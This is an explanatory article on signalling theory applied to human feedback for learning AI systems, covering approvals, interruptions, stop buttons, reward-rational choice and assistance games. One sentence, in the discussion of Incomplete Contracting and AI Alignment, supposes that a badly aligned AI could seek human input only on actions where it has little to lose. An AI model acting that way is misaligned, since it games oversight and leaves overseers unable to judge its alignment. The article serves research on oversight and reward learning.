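# Human feedback to a learning AI as cheap talk or costly signal

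## What are cheap talk and costly signals, and which kinds of human feedback are which?

Many AI systems learn what people want from their reactions, such as ratings, approvals, edits, complaints and commands to stop. Some of these reactions are better evidence than others. Signalling theory, in economics and biology, studies how one party can credibly inform another about something that only the first can observe. Its best-known idea is that a costly act is harder to fake than talk. This suggests that a person who goes to the trouble of stopping a machine gives it better information than a person who clicks a thumbs-up. Whether that is right depends a lot on which kind of cost is meant.

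Suppose a coding agent asks a programmer for permission before each action. The programmer clicks "approve" forty times in an afternoon, then interrupts the forty-first action. A naive learner would record forty good actions and one bad one.

An invented example shows what is wrong with that. Suppose one action in twenty is bad, and the programmer reads only one request in five and approves the rest unread. When they do read, they interrupt every bad action and, by mistake, one good action in a hundred. An approval then lowers the chance that an action is bad from 5% to about 4%, while an interruption raises it to 84%. More approvals may not help much either. If all forty actions shared one flaw, and the programmer decided afresh each time whether to read, the chance of forty approvals in a row would be 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1 in 7,500. But if four in five programmers read nothing and the rest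 read everything, that chance is still 80%, and forty approvals are no stronger evidence against the flaw than one.

The interruption is informative because the programmer would seldom have interrupted a good action. The arithmetic does not include the cost of interrupting, which could matter only as one possible reason why people behave differently when the action is bad.

The two acts also differ in who initiated them. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes feedback that a system requests from feedback that a person volunteers. The forty approvals answered a request, so the agent knows how the cases came up. The programmer chose when to interrupt, and that choice is also evidence. Metz and colleagues add that where feedback is optional, an AI can treat silence as agreement, and that a voluntary thumbs up or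 down probably marks a very good or very bad response.

### The signalling game

Economists model such exchanges as a signalling game. The sender has a type, meaning whatever the sender knows and the receiver does not. The sender chooses a message. The receiver sees the message but not the type, and chooses a response. In the example the programmer is the sender and the agent the receiver. The type is how good or bad the action is for the programmer, the messages are approving and interrupting, and the response is what the agent does next. The receiver updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

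P(bad | message) = P(message | bad) × P(bad) / P(message)

In a separating outcome, different types of sender send different messages, so the message reveals the sender's type. In a pooling outcome, such as forty approvals given without reading, all types send the same message, so it reveals nothing about the sender's type.

Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that, in theory, the sender may babble to no effect, but the message can be informative when the two sides' interests are sufficiently aligned. Two friends choosing a restaurant, for example, have little reason to lie about what they feel like eating.

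A costly signal is an action that is worth its cost only to some senders, so taking it reveals something about the sender. The founding example is Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, which *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) brings into the AI literature. In the model, an employer cannot see applicants' ability but offers a higher wage to those with a certain level of education. If education is sufficiently more costly for less able applicants, only the able ones find it worth getting. The employer can then infer ability from a diploma, even though education does not increase ability in the model. If everyone found the diploma worth its cost, everyone would get one, and the employer would learn nothing from it, however expensive it was.

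### What the AI is trying to learn

Reward learning means inferring from people's behaviour or feedback what they want an AI to pursue. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a single recipe covers many kinds of feedback. Treat whatever the person did as a choice among options, work out which robot behaviour each option stands for, and assume that people tend to choose the behaviour they value more:

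P(c | r) ∝ exp(β × r(ψ(c)))

In this formula only, c is the option the person chose, not a cost. ψ(c) is the behaviour that the option stands for, and r is the value the person places on that behaviour. The rationality parameter β measures how closely the person's choices match their true values. The person picks at random when β is zero and almost always picks the best option when β is large.

Under this recipe, switching a robot off counts as a choice between two outcomes. The person could have let the robot finish what it was doing, but preferred that it stop where it was. The robot should therefore conclude that its plan was probably worse than standing still, and apply this lesson to similar situations.

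The formula has no term for the trouble of giving feedback. Jeon and colleagues note that human time is valuable, but they treat this as something to weigh when the robot decides which kind of question to ask. What they call meta-choice is closer to signalling. A person who turns a robot off has also decided against correcting it or explaining the problem, and the robot can learn from that decision too.

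*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, as a game in which a person and an AI both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards, while earlier examples mostly had around ten or fewer. In a variant from *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), what the person wants can change from round to round.

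When the person and the AI share a payoff, a costly signal could serve a different purpose. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) make the person the sender and the robot the receiver. They conclude that the person has no incentive to deceive a robot that is trying to maximise the person's own payoff, at least when random error does not distort the person's choices. This removes the usual reason for demanding a costly signal, which is that senders would otherwise lie. But a person who shares the AI's goal can still carelessly approve without reading, so if cost helps here, it helps by showing that the person looked, or that the matter was important enough to bother with.

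### Three costs that are easy to confuse

Judging effort is the work a person does to find out whether the AI's behaviour is good. Sending cost (c) is the cost of delivering the feedback once the person has judged. Stopping the AI also leaves work undone, which is a separate loss from both.

A warehouse example from Tong (2026), *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows the difference between the cost of sending feedback, the loss from mistaken feedback and the effort of judging. A robot proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound, which the operator on the floor cannot see. The grasp is worth +430 on average if the bracket holds and −840 if it does not, and the operator puts the chance of a bad bracket at 30%. Overseeing the robot costs her nothing, so her sending cost is zero, but halting a safe grasp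 would still lose 430 on average. No amount of effort would let her judge whether the grasp is safe, because she cannot read the sensors.

Given what she knows, the grasp has an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let it go ahead even if the robot asked her first. The robot would be wrong to take her trust as evidence that the shelf is safe, because she has private knowledge about what she values but not about the bracket.

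Each cost supports a different inference. Effort spent judging improves the opinion behind a message, but the receiver usually cannot see that effort, because an approval is the same click whether the person read for ten minutes or not at all. The effort of sending a message affects which messages arrive. People put up with small faults rather than write a paragraph about them, so complaints tend to concern larger faults, and the absence of complaints is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. A person deciding whether to stop the AI already takes lost work into account. In Jeon and colleagues' method, lost work lowers the value of standing still with the task half done, so an AI that gave a stop extra weight for that loss would count it twice.

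Researchers do not always keep these apart. Metz and colleagues rate feedback types by "ease", which combines mental effort with time. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot study, treats physical and mental effort separately. Comparing robot behaviours spared people the physical work of guiding the robot by hand, and the study found no evidence that the comparisons increased their mental workload.

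The table compares common kinds of feedback on the three costs. The entries describe typical cases, and a different interface could change most of them.

| Feedback | Judging effort | Sending cost (c) | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating | From none to a full check; needs a consistent scale | One click | None |
| Pairwise comparison | Two outputs to inspect, but no scale to maintain | One click | None |
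| Approval | From none to a full check | One click | None; the action goes ahead |
| Written critique | Enough to name a fault | Minutes of writing | Usually none |
| Correction | Enough to find the fault and know something better | The work of making the change | The part the person replaces |
| Takeover | Watching while the AI acts | The work of doing the task oneself | The AI's contribution from then on |
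| Shutdown command | From a glance to long supervision | Often one press | Anything unfinished or unsaved |

Star ratings and pairwise comparisons come closest to cheap talk. They take almost no effort, they commit the person to nothing, and nobody else can check a report of taste. Comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), but each one conveys relatively little information. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes binary ratings as fast and low-effort, but notes that training a robot takes more of them.

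An approval also takes only a click, but it is not strictly cheap talk when it releases an action, because the command then runs and the programmer lives with the result. A written critique isn't strictly cheap talk either, because it takes time to write and can be checkable. For example, if a user writes that a function fails on empty input, the agent can run the function to check.

Corrections and takeovers usually take effort, which makes them the best candidates for costly signals. They also show the AI what to do instead, so they may be informative even when they take little effort. A shutdown command doesn't show the AI what to do instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats emergency stops as a supplement to other feedback for this reason and because they are infrequent.

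The stop button also shows most clearly that an intervention isn't always costly. Pressing it can take a fraction of a second, and if the agent has saved its progress and can resume, the person loses almost nothing. If the agent is six hours into a job with no saved state, stopping it may waste the day. Feedback can also be costly without being an intervention, as when a lawyer spends an hour comparing two long contracts and then gives the answer with one click.

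### Two claims, and where they come from

The costly-signal argument about feedback contains two claims. The first is that costlier feedback is more reliable, meaning it more often matches what the person would want after a careful look. The second is that an AI should therefore give it more weight. The first may well be true, but the second could still be false. People might exaggerate once they learned that more effort gave them more influence. And an AI whose model of the person already accounts for approvals given without reading may not need the extra weight.

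No single paper seems to make the whole argument, though one may exist outside the machine-learning preprints. Its parts come from signalling theory, reward learning, the study of strategic voting, and experiments on people working with machines.

Benavoli and colleagues model a person sending messages to a robot, but in their basic model the messages are cheap talk. When they add a cost, it grows with the length of the message and is subtracted from the payoff. As a result, a robot that is certain of the person's wishes never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. The cost can't act as a signal in their model, because each type has only one message to send. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* applies Spence's idea with the roles reversed. It suggests that an AI's willingness to seek human input might signal its alignment, since having a human override its choice costs a badly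 aligned AI more. It also warns that a badly aligned AI could ask only about actions where it has little to lose.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) is the closest precedent for the claim about reliability. In its setting, several people with different preferences take turns operating a shared robot, which later acts on behalf of them all. Someone can mislead the robot by demonstrating a false preference, but they receive the outcome they demonstrate. A person who gets a reward of 0.6 from one option and 0.2 from another gives up 0.4 each time they pretend to prefer the worse one. This deterrent weakens when people care very little about the demonstration phase. The only deterministic rules for choosing what the robot does that then give nobody a reason to strategise are dictatorships and rules that choose between only two outcomes. In a follow-up,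 Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that people reveal their preferences truthfully if they earn a large enough share of the reward through their own actions.

The cost in these models applies to misleading messages, whereas writing a complaint takes effort for honest and dishonest senders alike. And when one person and one AI share a payoff, they have no such conflict of interest for a cost to offset.

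## When does a message have to be costly to be believed?

A message that costs nothing to send can be believable if the sender and the receiver want nearly the same thing. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a sender can convey when the two want slightly different things.

Suppose several teams share one coding agent, and a programmer reports a bug to it. The programmer knows how urgent the bug is, a number t that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't know t and has to choose a priority, a. It wants the priority to match the urgency. The programmer would like their own team's bugs to rank a little higher than that, by an amount b. Each side loses the square of the distance between the priority and the one it wanted:

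agent's loss = (a − t)²

programmer's loss = (a − t − b)²

If b is zero, the programmer can report t exactly and the agent can believe it. If b is 0.1, the agent can no longer rely on exact reports. If the agent took reports literally, the programmer would report 0.6 for a bug of urgency 0.5. If the agent expected this and subtracted 0.1, the programmer would add 0.2 instead, and so on.

Coarse labels are more credible. Suppose programmers call a bug "minor" if its urgency is below 0.3 and "urgent" otherwise. The agent's best response is to set the bug's priority to the average urgency for its label, 0.15 or 0.65. A programmer whose bug has urgency 0.25 would like a priority of 0.35. The only way to exaggerate is to call the bug urgent, which would overshoot that priority by 0.30. Calling it minor undershoots by only 0.20, so the programmer tells the truth.

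The split falls where the programmer is indifferent between the two labels, which means that their preferred priority lies halfway between the agent's two responses:

t₁ + b = ½ × [t₁/2 + (1 + t₁)/2], so t₁ = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the split is at 0.3. It reaches zero at b = 0.25, and at that value or above, cheap talk conveys nothing. Under standard assumptions, Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the sender reveals only which interval the truth lies in. An equilibrium is an outcome in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

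In this example, N labels can all carry meaning only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. A five-star scale therefore needs b below 0.025. With b = 0.1, a scale can carry no more information than a two-point one, however many stars it has.

A babbling equilibrium also exists for every value of b, including zero. If the agent ignores the labels, programmers have no reason to choose them carefully, and the agent is right to ignore carelessly chosen labels.

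### A cost that differs between senders

When interests conflict too much for free messages to be believed, adding a cost can sometimes restore communication. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) illustrates this with a numerical example. Half the workers produce 1 and the other half produce 2. Reaching education level y costs the less able workers y and the more able workers y/2. The employer believes that workers with at least education level y* produce 2 and that the rest produce 1, and pays each worker the amount it believes they produce.

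Getting the required education, y*, raises anyone's wage by 1. That isn't worth it for a less able worker if y* is above 1, but it is for a more able worker as long as y*/2 is below 1, meaning y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. At 1.5, for example, a less able worker would end up with 0.5 by studying, and a more able worker with 1.25, while either would get 1 without studying. The employer's belief is then correct, so the employer has no reason to change it.

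If education cost both groups y, they would make the same choice, because they would face the same gain and the same cost. Spence shows that a useless education requirement can still survive. Suppose the employer pays the average product, 1.5, to everyone with 0.4 units of education and only 1 to anyone without. Everyone then gets the 0.4 units, because skipping them would save 0.4 in costs but lose 0.5 in wages. The workers bear that cost, and the employer learns nothing about them. A compulsory comment box on every rating could easily have the same result, with every rater making the effort and the AI learning nothing from it.

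Even when a signal costs some senders more than others, it doesn't always distinguish them. Spence notes that if education came only in amounts of one or three units, three would cost the more able workers too much and one wouldn't set them apart from the less able. An interface that offers only a single click or a half-hour form has a similar gap.

Economists call the general requirement the single-crossing condition. In the version in *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), if a lower type is indifferent between a small signal and a larger one that earns a better response, every higher type strictly prefers the larger one. The condition applies to the whole payoff, so a message can separate types that differ in costs, benefits, or both, as long as the benefit of sending it exceeds the cost for some types and not for others.

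Separating the groups can also leave everyone worse off. Without signalling, every worker in Spence's example would earn 1.5. With an education requirement of 1.5, the less able get 1 and the more able get 1.25 after paying for their education. *Lecture 3* (Wolitzky, 2024), part of an MIT course on game theory, explains why economists often expect the lowest requirement that separates the groups. A less able worker could never gain by going above that level, so an employer should infer that anyone who goes slightly above it is more able. Here the lowest such requirement is 1, which leaves the more able workers with 1.5, the same as they would get without signalling. Sorting has real value where it puts the right people in the right jobs, as Spence acknowledges, but raising the requirement beyond the minimum doesn't improve the sorting.

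### A cost that is the same for everyone

Austen-Smith and Banks (2000), in *Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, let the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model burn money as well as talk for free. Burning money means giving something up in a way that benefits nobody. Burning a given amount costs every type of sender the same, so by Spence's logic alone it should reveal nothing.

A costly signal can reveal exactly how urgent a bug is, because programmers with more urgent bugs gain more from the same increase in priority. Suppose programmers can give up some of their team's computing credits when they report a bug, and the agent sets a higher priority the more they give up. If programmers want a priority that exceeds the bug's urgency t by b = 0.1, the schedule that reveals urgency exactly has them give up 2bt, which is 0.2 times the urgency. Raising the priority from 0.8 to 0.9 then takes an extra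 0.02 in credits. A programmer whose bug has urgency 0.9 wants a priority of 1.0, so the increase cuts their loss from 0.04 to 0.01, which is worth the extra credits. A programmer whose bug has urgency 0.8 wants a priority of 0.9, and the same increase cuts their loss by only 0.01, so they keep the credits.

Kartik (2005), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem, but proved that full revelation is still a possible equilibrium. He also showed that, except in knife-edge cases, cheap talk can distinguish between senders who have burned the same amount of money only if it could have conveyed something without any money being burned.

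Full revelation is expensive for the sender. The table gives the average losses in the bug example when b is 0.1.

| Outcome | Agent's average loss | Programmer's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing conveyed | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Two free labels | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Urgency fully revealed by burning credits | 0 | 0.110, of which 0.100 is burned credits |

The agent does best when programmers burn credits, but the programmers would be better off saying nothing. The two free labels remain an equilibrium when burning is possible, so the theory doesn't guarantee that programmers will burn credits.

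Intervening in an AI's work looks more like burned money than like Spence's education, because the cost is the same whatever the AI is about to do. Suppose a programmer needs two minutes to stop an agent and restart it, whether the agent is about to delete a database or choose a clumsy variable name. Most people would spend two minutes to save the database but not to fix the name, because the benefit is very different. The next section works out the intervention threshold, which depends on this difference in benefit.

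Whether the cost of stopping a plan depends on the type is partly a matter of accounting. Stopping a good plan throws away good work, while stopping a bad one doesn't. That lost work can count as either a cost of stopping or a reduction in its benefit, as long as it is counted only once, and single crossing depends only on the difference between benefit and cost.

Pressing a stop button also differs from burning money, which does nothing except change what the receiver believes. People would press the button even if the machine never learned from it, because it stops the machine. Biologists call an act a signal if it evolved to change the receiver's behaviour, and a cue if it merely happens to be informative, like the rustle that reveals a foraging bird. An intervention starts out as a cue. It becomes partly a signal once people know that the AI learns from it, and they might then begin to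 stage interventions to influence what it learns.

Corrections can be closer to Spence's case, though the hidden trait they signal is different. Someone who understands a program can write a working fix in five minutes, while someone who doesn't might need a day. A good fix is therefore evidence that its author knows the code. It is weaker evidence about how much the fault mattered, since an expert may fix a small fault because it takes little effort. Spence makes a similar point about jobs, where the same credential can signal one kind of ability and not another.

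### Peacocks and begging chicks

The belief that signals must be costly to be honest comes at least as much from biology as from economics. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that females can trust ornaments such as the peacock's plumage as evidence of a male's quality because these ornaments are handicaps that reduce his chances of survival. He later extended this handicap principle to all biological signals. Many biologists were sceptical until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model in which signals are honest because a bigger signal costs a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. This is essentially Spence's condition, and Grafen presented the model as vindicating Zahavi.

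Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that Grafen's model does not support Zahavi's principle. In the model, males invest as much in the signal as their condition makes worthwhile, which is efficient, whereas Zahavi thought that waste itself kept signals honest. They conclude that the costs honest signallers incur are neither sufficient nor necessary for honesty, and that differences in benefit can sustain it too. They also cite many field studies in which signals had low production costs or were often dishonest. They want the principle retired, but their criticism still allows Grafen's mathematics to describe some signals.

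The Sir Philip Sidney game shows what making a signal costly can and can't achieve between relatives. John Maynard Smith devised it to study chicks begging for food, and named it after a dying soldier said to have given his water to another man. In its simplest form, a parent can give food to a chick that is either needy or healthy. Giving lowers the parent's own chance of survival by *d*. Going without food lowers a needy chick's chance by *a* and a healthy chick's by a smaller amount, *b*. (This *b* is unrelated to the bias in the bug example.) Begging lowers any chick's chance by *c*. Each animal values the other's survival at a fraction *r* of its own, where *r* is their relatedness.

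If r = ½, a = 0.8, b = 0.3 and d = 0.2, the parent wants to feed a needy chick, because half of 0.8 is more than 0.2, but not a healthy one, because half of 0.3 is less. A healthy chick would still want the food, because it would gain 0.3 and count only half the parent's loss of 0.2, for a net gain of 0.2. A needy chick's net gain is 0.7. If begging costs between 0.2 and 0.7, only needy chicks beg, and the parent can safely feed every chick that does. As with burned money, both types face the same cost but get different benefits.

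With the same d, a healthy chick wants food that the parent would rather keep whenever b lies between r × d and d/r. That range runs from 0.1 to 0.4 when r = ½, and it shrinks to nothing as relatedness, r, rises to 1, because both ends become 0.2. A chick that valued its parent's survival as much as its own would never ask for food that the parent didn't want to give, so the parent could believe it even if begging were costless.

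Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997), in *Signalling Among Relatives. I. When is signalling too costly?*, showed that costly signalling in this game can be stable and still leave both animals worse off than no signalling. Using the numbers above, suppose half of all chicks are needy, and score each outcome by an animal's own survival plus half the other's. If begging reduces a chick's survival by 0.2, the smallest reduction that could keep healthy chicks from begging, the chick averages 1.2 and the parent 1.275. If the parent feeds every chick and none beg, the chick gets 1.4 and the parent 1.3. *Maynard Smith revisited* (2025) found something similar with artificial agents that learned the game by trial and error. Within a certain range of payoffs, most learned to hand over the resource without any signal.

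The counterpart for an AI would be to take an easy precaution every time. For example, an agent that makes a backup before each deletion doesn't need to find out which deletions somebody would have paid to prevent.

Bergstrom and Lachmann then argued that relatives can also communicate with cost-free signals, as long as the signals are coarse. Chicks whose levels of need fall anywhere within a broad range would send the same signal, much like the programmers who call every bug above 0.3 urgent. Kane and Zollman (2015) simulated evolution in the Sir Philip Sidney game in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories of Signaling*, and found that it was far more likely to produce partly honest signalling than the fully honest, costly kind.

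Honest signals can cost nothing even when the two sides want different things. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) constructed examples of this in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*. In these cases, the penalty for lying deters liars, and honest senders need not incur it. Tax returns work roughly this way, since filing a true one costs little and the fines fall on false ones. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* similarly concludes that low-cost signals can evolve among animals that meet repeatedly, despite their conflicting interests.

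### When the person and the AI want the same thing

In an assistance game, the human and the AI share the same payoff. This corresponds to a bias of zero in Crawford and Sobel's model and a relatedness of one in the Sir Philip Sidney game, so feedback can be fully credible without being costly.

It also follows that making feedback costly can't help such a pair, at least if the person knows what they want and both sides understand the messages. Suppose a costly message that the person sometimes sends became free. The person could still send it on the same occasions, the AI could still draw the same conclusions, and they would save the cost. They might also find a better plan, such as sending the message more often. Whatever joint plan is best for one of them is best for the other, so neither has a reason to depart from it.

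The argument shows only that a good equilibrium exists, but babbling, in which feedback carries no information and the AI ignores it, is also an equilibrium. If an AI has learned from years of careless thumbs-up clicks to ignore them, a careful person gains nothing by clicking carefully, and the two can stay stuck even though they want the same thing. They need a convention about what the clicks mean. Costly signals might help establish one, but an explanation could do so with less effort.

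The shared payoff must also include the person's effort. An AI whose payoff counted only how well the task went would seek more feedback than the person wanted to give. The person still wouldn't lie about the task, but might save effort by clicking "approve" without reading. Charging for the click would do little to resolve this conflict over effort.

A costly signal can still show how much is at stake, even between partners who trust each other. If someone walks across a building to switch a robot off, the robot can infer that the matter was worth the walk. But a person who shares the robot's goal could convey the same thing without the walk by choosing "serious" from a menu, and the robot could believe it. The robot learns more from the walk only if there was no such menu, or if people use "serious" too loosely for it to mean much.

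A costly message can also show that the sender took care. Free labels could again convey most of this, with one button for "looks fine" and another for "I ran it and it works", since a person with no reason to mislead the AI would press the right one. But people can be wrong about how carefully they have looked, so "I checked this thoroughly" shows only that they think they did. A bug report that includes a failing test is better evidence because it shows that somebody ran the code. The test is useful as evidence of competence, and it would be just as useful if it had taken no effort to write.

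The argument for requiring costly messages applies again when the person giving feedback has other aims. The programmers who share a coding agent are one example, since each wants their own bugs fixed first. Raters who want to finish quickly or push a model towards their own views are another, which a later section covers.

The conflict can also come from the AI. Suppose the programmer wants a bug to get exactly the priority it deserves, but the agent prefers new features and aims 0.1 below the true urgency. The split between "minor" and "urgent" again falls at 0.3, because it depends only on the gap between the two sides' aims. The programmer therefore has as much reason to exaggerate as if the bias were their own, and an AI can't tell from inflated complaints alone whether it or its users are biased.

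Where interests conflict, the cost has to be large enough to matter. Kartik proved that if the most a sender can burn is very small, every equilibrium is close to one with cheap talk alone. In the bug example, fully revealing urgency would require the programmer with the most urgent bug to burn 0.2. The programmer loses the same amount when a priority is off by about 0.45, nearly half the range. An extra click or a confirmation box would fall far short of that, unless the bug's priority hardly mattered.

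## What should an AI infer when a person pays to intervene, or stays silent?

Suppose a programmer can see what a coding agent is about to do, knows how good or bad it would be for them, and can stop it at a sending cost of c. Let U be the plan's value to the programmer, compared with the agent stopping where it is. Any work that stopping would waste is therefore already part of U. Letting the plan run gives the programmer U and stopping it gives them −c, so they stop it only if

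U < −c

If stopping a plan takes the programmer two minutes, a stop shows that they expected the plan to do more harm than losing two minutes would. Silence shows only that they expected any harm to be too small to be worth the two minutes, not that the plan was good.

How far the agent should revise its opinion depends on what its plans are usually like. As an invented example, suppose U follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that half of all plans are harmful and about two-thirds have values between −1 and 1. The average values on the two sides of the threshold are then

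average U after a stop = −φ(c) / Φ(−c)

average U after silence = φ(c) / Φ(c)

where φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c and Φ(c) is the share of the curve that lies below c.

| Sending cost c | Share of plans stopped | Average U after a stop | Average U after silence | Harmful share of plans that run | Information per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.80 | +0.80 | 0% | 1 bit |
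| 0.5 | 31% | −1.14 | +0.51 | 28% | 0.89 bits |
| 1 | 16% | −1.53 | +0.29 | 41% | 0.63 bits |
| 2 | 2% | −2.37 | +0.06 | 49% | 0.16 bits |

When stopping is free, a stop and a silence are equally strong evidence. When the cost c is 1, a stop indicates almost twice as much harm as a free stop does, but 41% of the plans the programmer lets run are harmful. When c is 2, the agent learns almost nothing from silence.

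The last column shows how much the agent learns from each plan on average. A yes-or-no signal carries one bit if both answers are equally likely, and less if the agent can usually guess the answer in advance. Raising the cost from 0 to 1 makes each stop stronger evidence, but the agent learns less overall because the person stays silent 84% of the time, and silence is now much weaker evidence.

The programmer loses as well. A free stop button is worth 0.40 per plan to them compared with having no way to stop the agent, but a button with a cost of 1 is worth only 0.08. Making the button harder to reach would make each stop stronger evidence for the agent, but would leave both the agent and the programmer worse off.

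### An AI that gets the cost wrong

Suppose c is 1 but the agent assumes that stopping is free. It then values a plan that drew no objection at +0.80, although such plans are worth only +0.29 on average. It would therefore repeat that plan rather than try a better one that it knows to be worth +0.5.

The agent also underreacts to stops, which it takes to mean −0.80 instead of −1.53. The two errors don't cancel, because silence is about five times as common as stops. The agent would believe its plans were worth 0.54 on average, when their true average is 0.

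An agent that assumes too high a cost overestimates the harm that a stop signals. If stopping is free but the agent assumes a cost of 1, it treats every stop as a sign of serious harm, and might abandon a whole kind of plan because one example was slightly worse than doing nothing.

An agent that wrongly assumed stopping was free would expect the programmer to stop half of its plans, but the programmer would stop only 16%. This difference would be the agent's only clue to its mistake, and the agent could instead explain it by concluding that its plans were better than it had thought.

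### Is the person content, or is stopping too much trouble?

If U has mean m and standard deviation s, the share of plans that the person stops is

P(stop) = Φ(−(c + m) / s)

Many combinations of cost and stakes give the same share. The table shows three that all lead the person to stop 16% of plans.

| Situation | m | s | c | Average U after silence | Harmful share of plans that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
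| Mixed plans, costly stop | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.29 | 41% |
| Mostly good plans, free stop | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1.29 | 0% |
| High stakes, very costly stop | 0 | 10 | 10 | +2.88 | 41% |

An agent that sees only how often people stop it can't tell whether they let it continue because they like its plan or because stopping it is too much trouble. A related problem affects all learning from choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons between two answers reveal only the difference between their values, so adding the same amount to both values doesn't change the comparison. Here the difference is U + c, the value of the plan plus the trouble of stopping it, so the person would behave the same way if the plan were a little better or if stopping it were a little more trouble.

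The agent needs other information to separate cost from stakes. Suppose the programmer can stop the agent at no cost on some days but needs two minutes to do it on others, while the mix of plans stays the same. If they stop 50% of plans on the no-cost days and 16% on the other days, the plans' mean value must be 0 and one standard deviation must be worth two minutes of their time. Somebody could also review a random sample of the plans that drew no objection.

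The simplest way to find out what an intervention means is to ask the person who made it. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had people supervise a simulated car and take over when it drove badly. The moment of takeover doesn't show how much bad driving the supervisor had already tolerated, so the researchers had supervisors rate each takeover on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash they could no longer prevent. On a simulated highway, a car that learned from these ratings crashed or left the road in 34% of drives, compared with 58% when the researchers replaced the ratings with the level of tolerance they had told the supervisors to aim for.

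The problem is worse when the cost of intervening differs between people. Suppose an office robot's plans affect two people. One can stop it with a word, but the robot doesn't recognise the other's speech, so that person has to cross the room to stop it, at a cost of 1. If their values for the robot's plans follow the distribution in the first example, the first person will stop half of the plans and the second will stop 16%. A robot that ignored the difference in cost would conclude that the second person was much happier with it.

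It would also make bad decisions for them. A plan that makes the first person 0.3 better off and the second 0.8 worse off would draw no objection from either, so the robot would keep following it despite the net loss. The same thing can happen to anyone who finds it harder to object, such as a person with a tremor, a new employee who doesn't want to seem difficult, or someone who has never found the settings menu.

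Giving each person their own rationality parameter, β, doesn't solve this problem. Liu and colleagues report that researchers often do this because ignoring differences between people biases what an AI learns. But the person who has to cross the room lets a plan worth −0.5 run because stopping it isn't worth the walk, not because they're careless. A model with no term for cost would treat that as a mistake, lower the person's β, and so give less weight to everything they do, including their stops, which are stronger evidence than the other person's. The model needs a separate cost, c, for each person, as well as a separate β.

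### Stopping as a choice between two outcomes

People sometimes stop good plans and overlook bad ones, so the threshold for intervening isn't perfectly sharp. Jeon and colleagues' method, reward-rational choice, allows for such mistakes through its rationality parameter β.

The choice set is the set of options open to the person, and the grounding function translates each option into robot behaviour. The robot needs this translation because it can estimate the value of a behaviour but not of a push or a button press. When a person compares two paths, the choice set is those two paths, which need no translation. When a person pushes a robot's arm, the choice set is every push they could have given, and the grounding function smoothly bends the robot's planned path to pass through the arm's new position. A punishment translates into the behaviour the person expected, since studies have found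 that people reward and punish robots relative to their expectations.

For an off switch, the comparison is between stopping partway and completing the planned path:

P(off) = exp(β × r(stopped)) / [exp(β × r(stopped)) + exp(β × r(completed))]

If the stopped path is worth 0 and the completed one is worth U, this simplifies to

P(off) = 1 / (1 + exp(βU))

In a footnote to an appendix, Jeon and colleagues say that it would be easy to add the person's own effort to the method. Stopping would then be worth −c instead of 0, which gives

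P(off) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(U + c)))

As β grows, this approaches the rule that people stop a plan only if U is below −c.

When the model allows for human mistakes, a cost discourages careless stops and so makes a stop stronger evidence that the plan is bad. This benefit doesn't appear under the sharp threshold. Suppose β is 2 and the plan is equally likely to be worth −0.5 or +0.5. When stopping is free, the person stops the good plan 27% of the time and the bad one 73% of the time. When stopping costs 1, those figures fall to 5% and 27%. A free stop therefore raises the chance that the plan is bad from 50% to 73%, and a costly one raises it to 85%. Silence lowers the chance from 50% to 27% when stopping is free, but only to 43% when it is costly.

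In this formula, no cost of stopping could raise the chance that the plan is bad above 88%. When stopping is very expensive, justified and mistaken stops are both rare, and the ratio between them hardly changes as the cost rises further.

Laborious feedback may also often be informative because the person chooses from more options. A person who demonstrates a task picks one path out of all possible paths, while a person who makes a comparison picks one out of two. In simulated navigation tasks, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations taught the robot most early on, when it knew little, and that comparisons became more useful later for settling the details. In a toy example from *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), demonstrations were the most informative feedback when the person was highly rational, but comparisons gained an advantage when the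 person made more mistakes. More laborious feedback can therefore be less informative if it gives people more chances to make mistakes.

### What the kind of feedback reveals

Jeon and colleagues model meta-choice, the choice between kinds of feedback, in two stages. The person first picks a kind of feedback, with a probability that depends on how good the resulting behaviour would be on average:

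P(kind of feedback) ∝ exp(β₀ × average value of the behaviour it would lead to)

They then pick a specific message of that kind in the usual way. β₀ measures how well people choose between kinds of feedback, which may differ from how well they use each kind.

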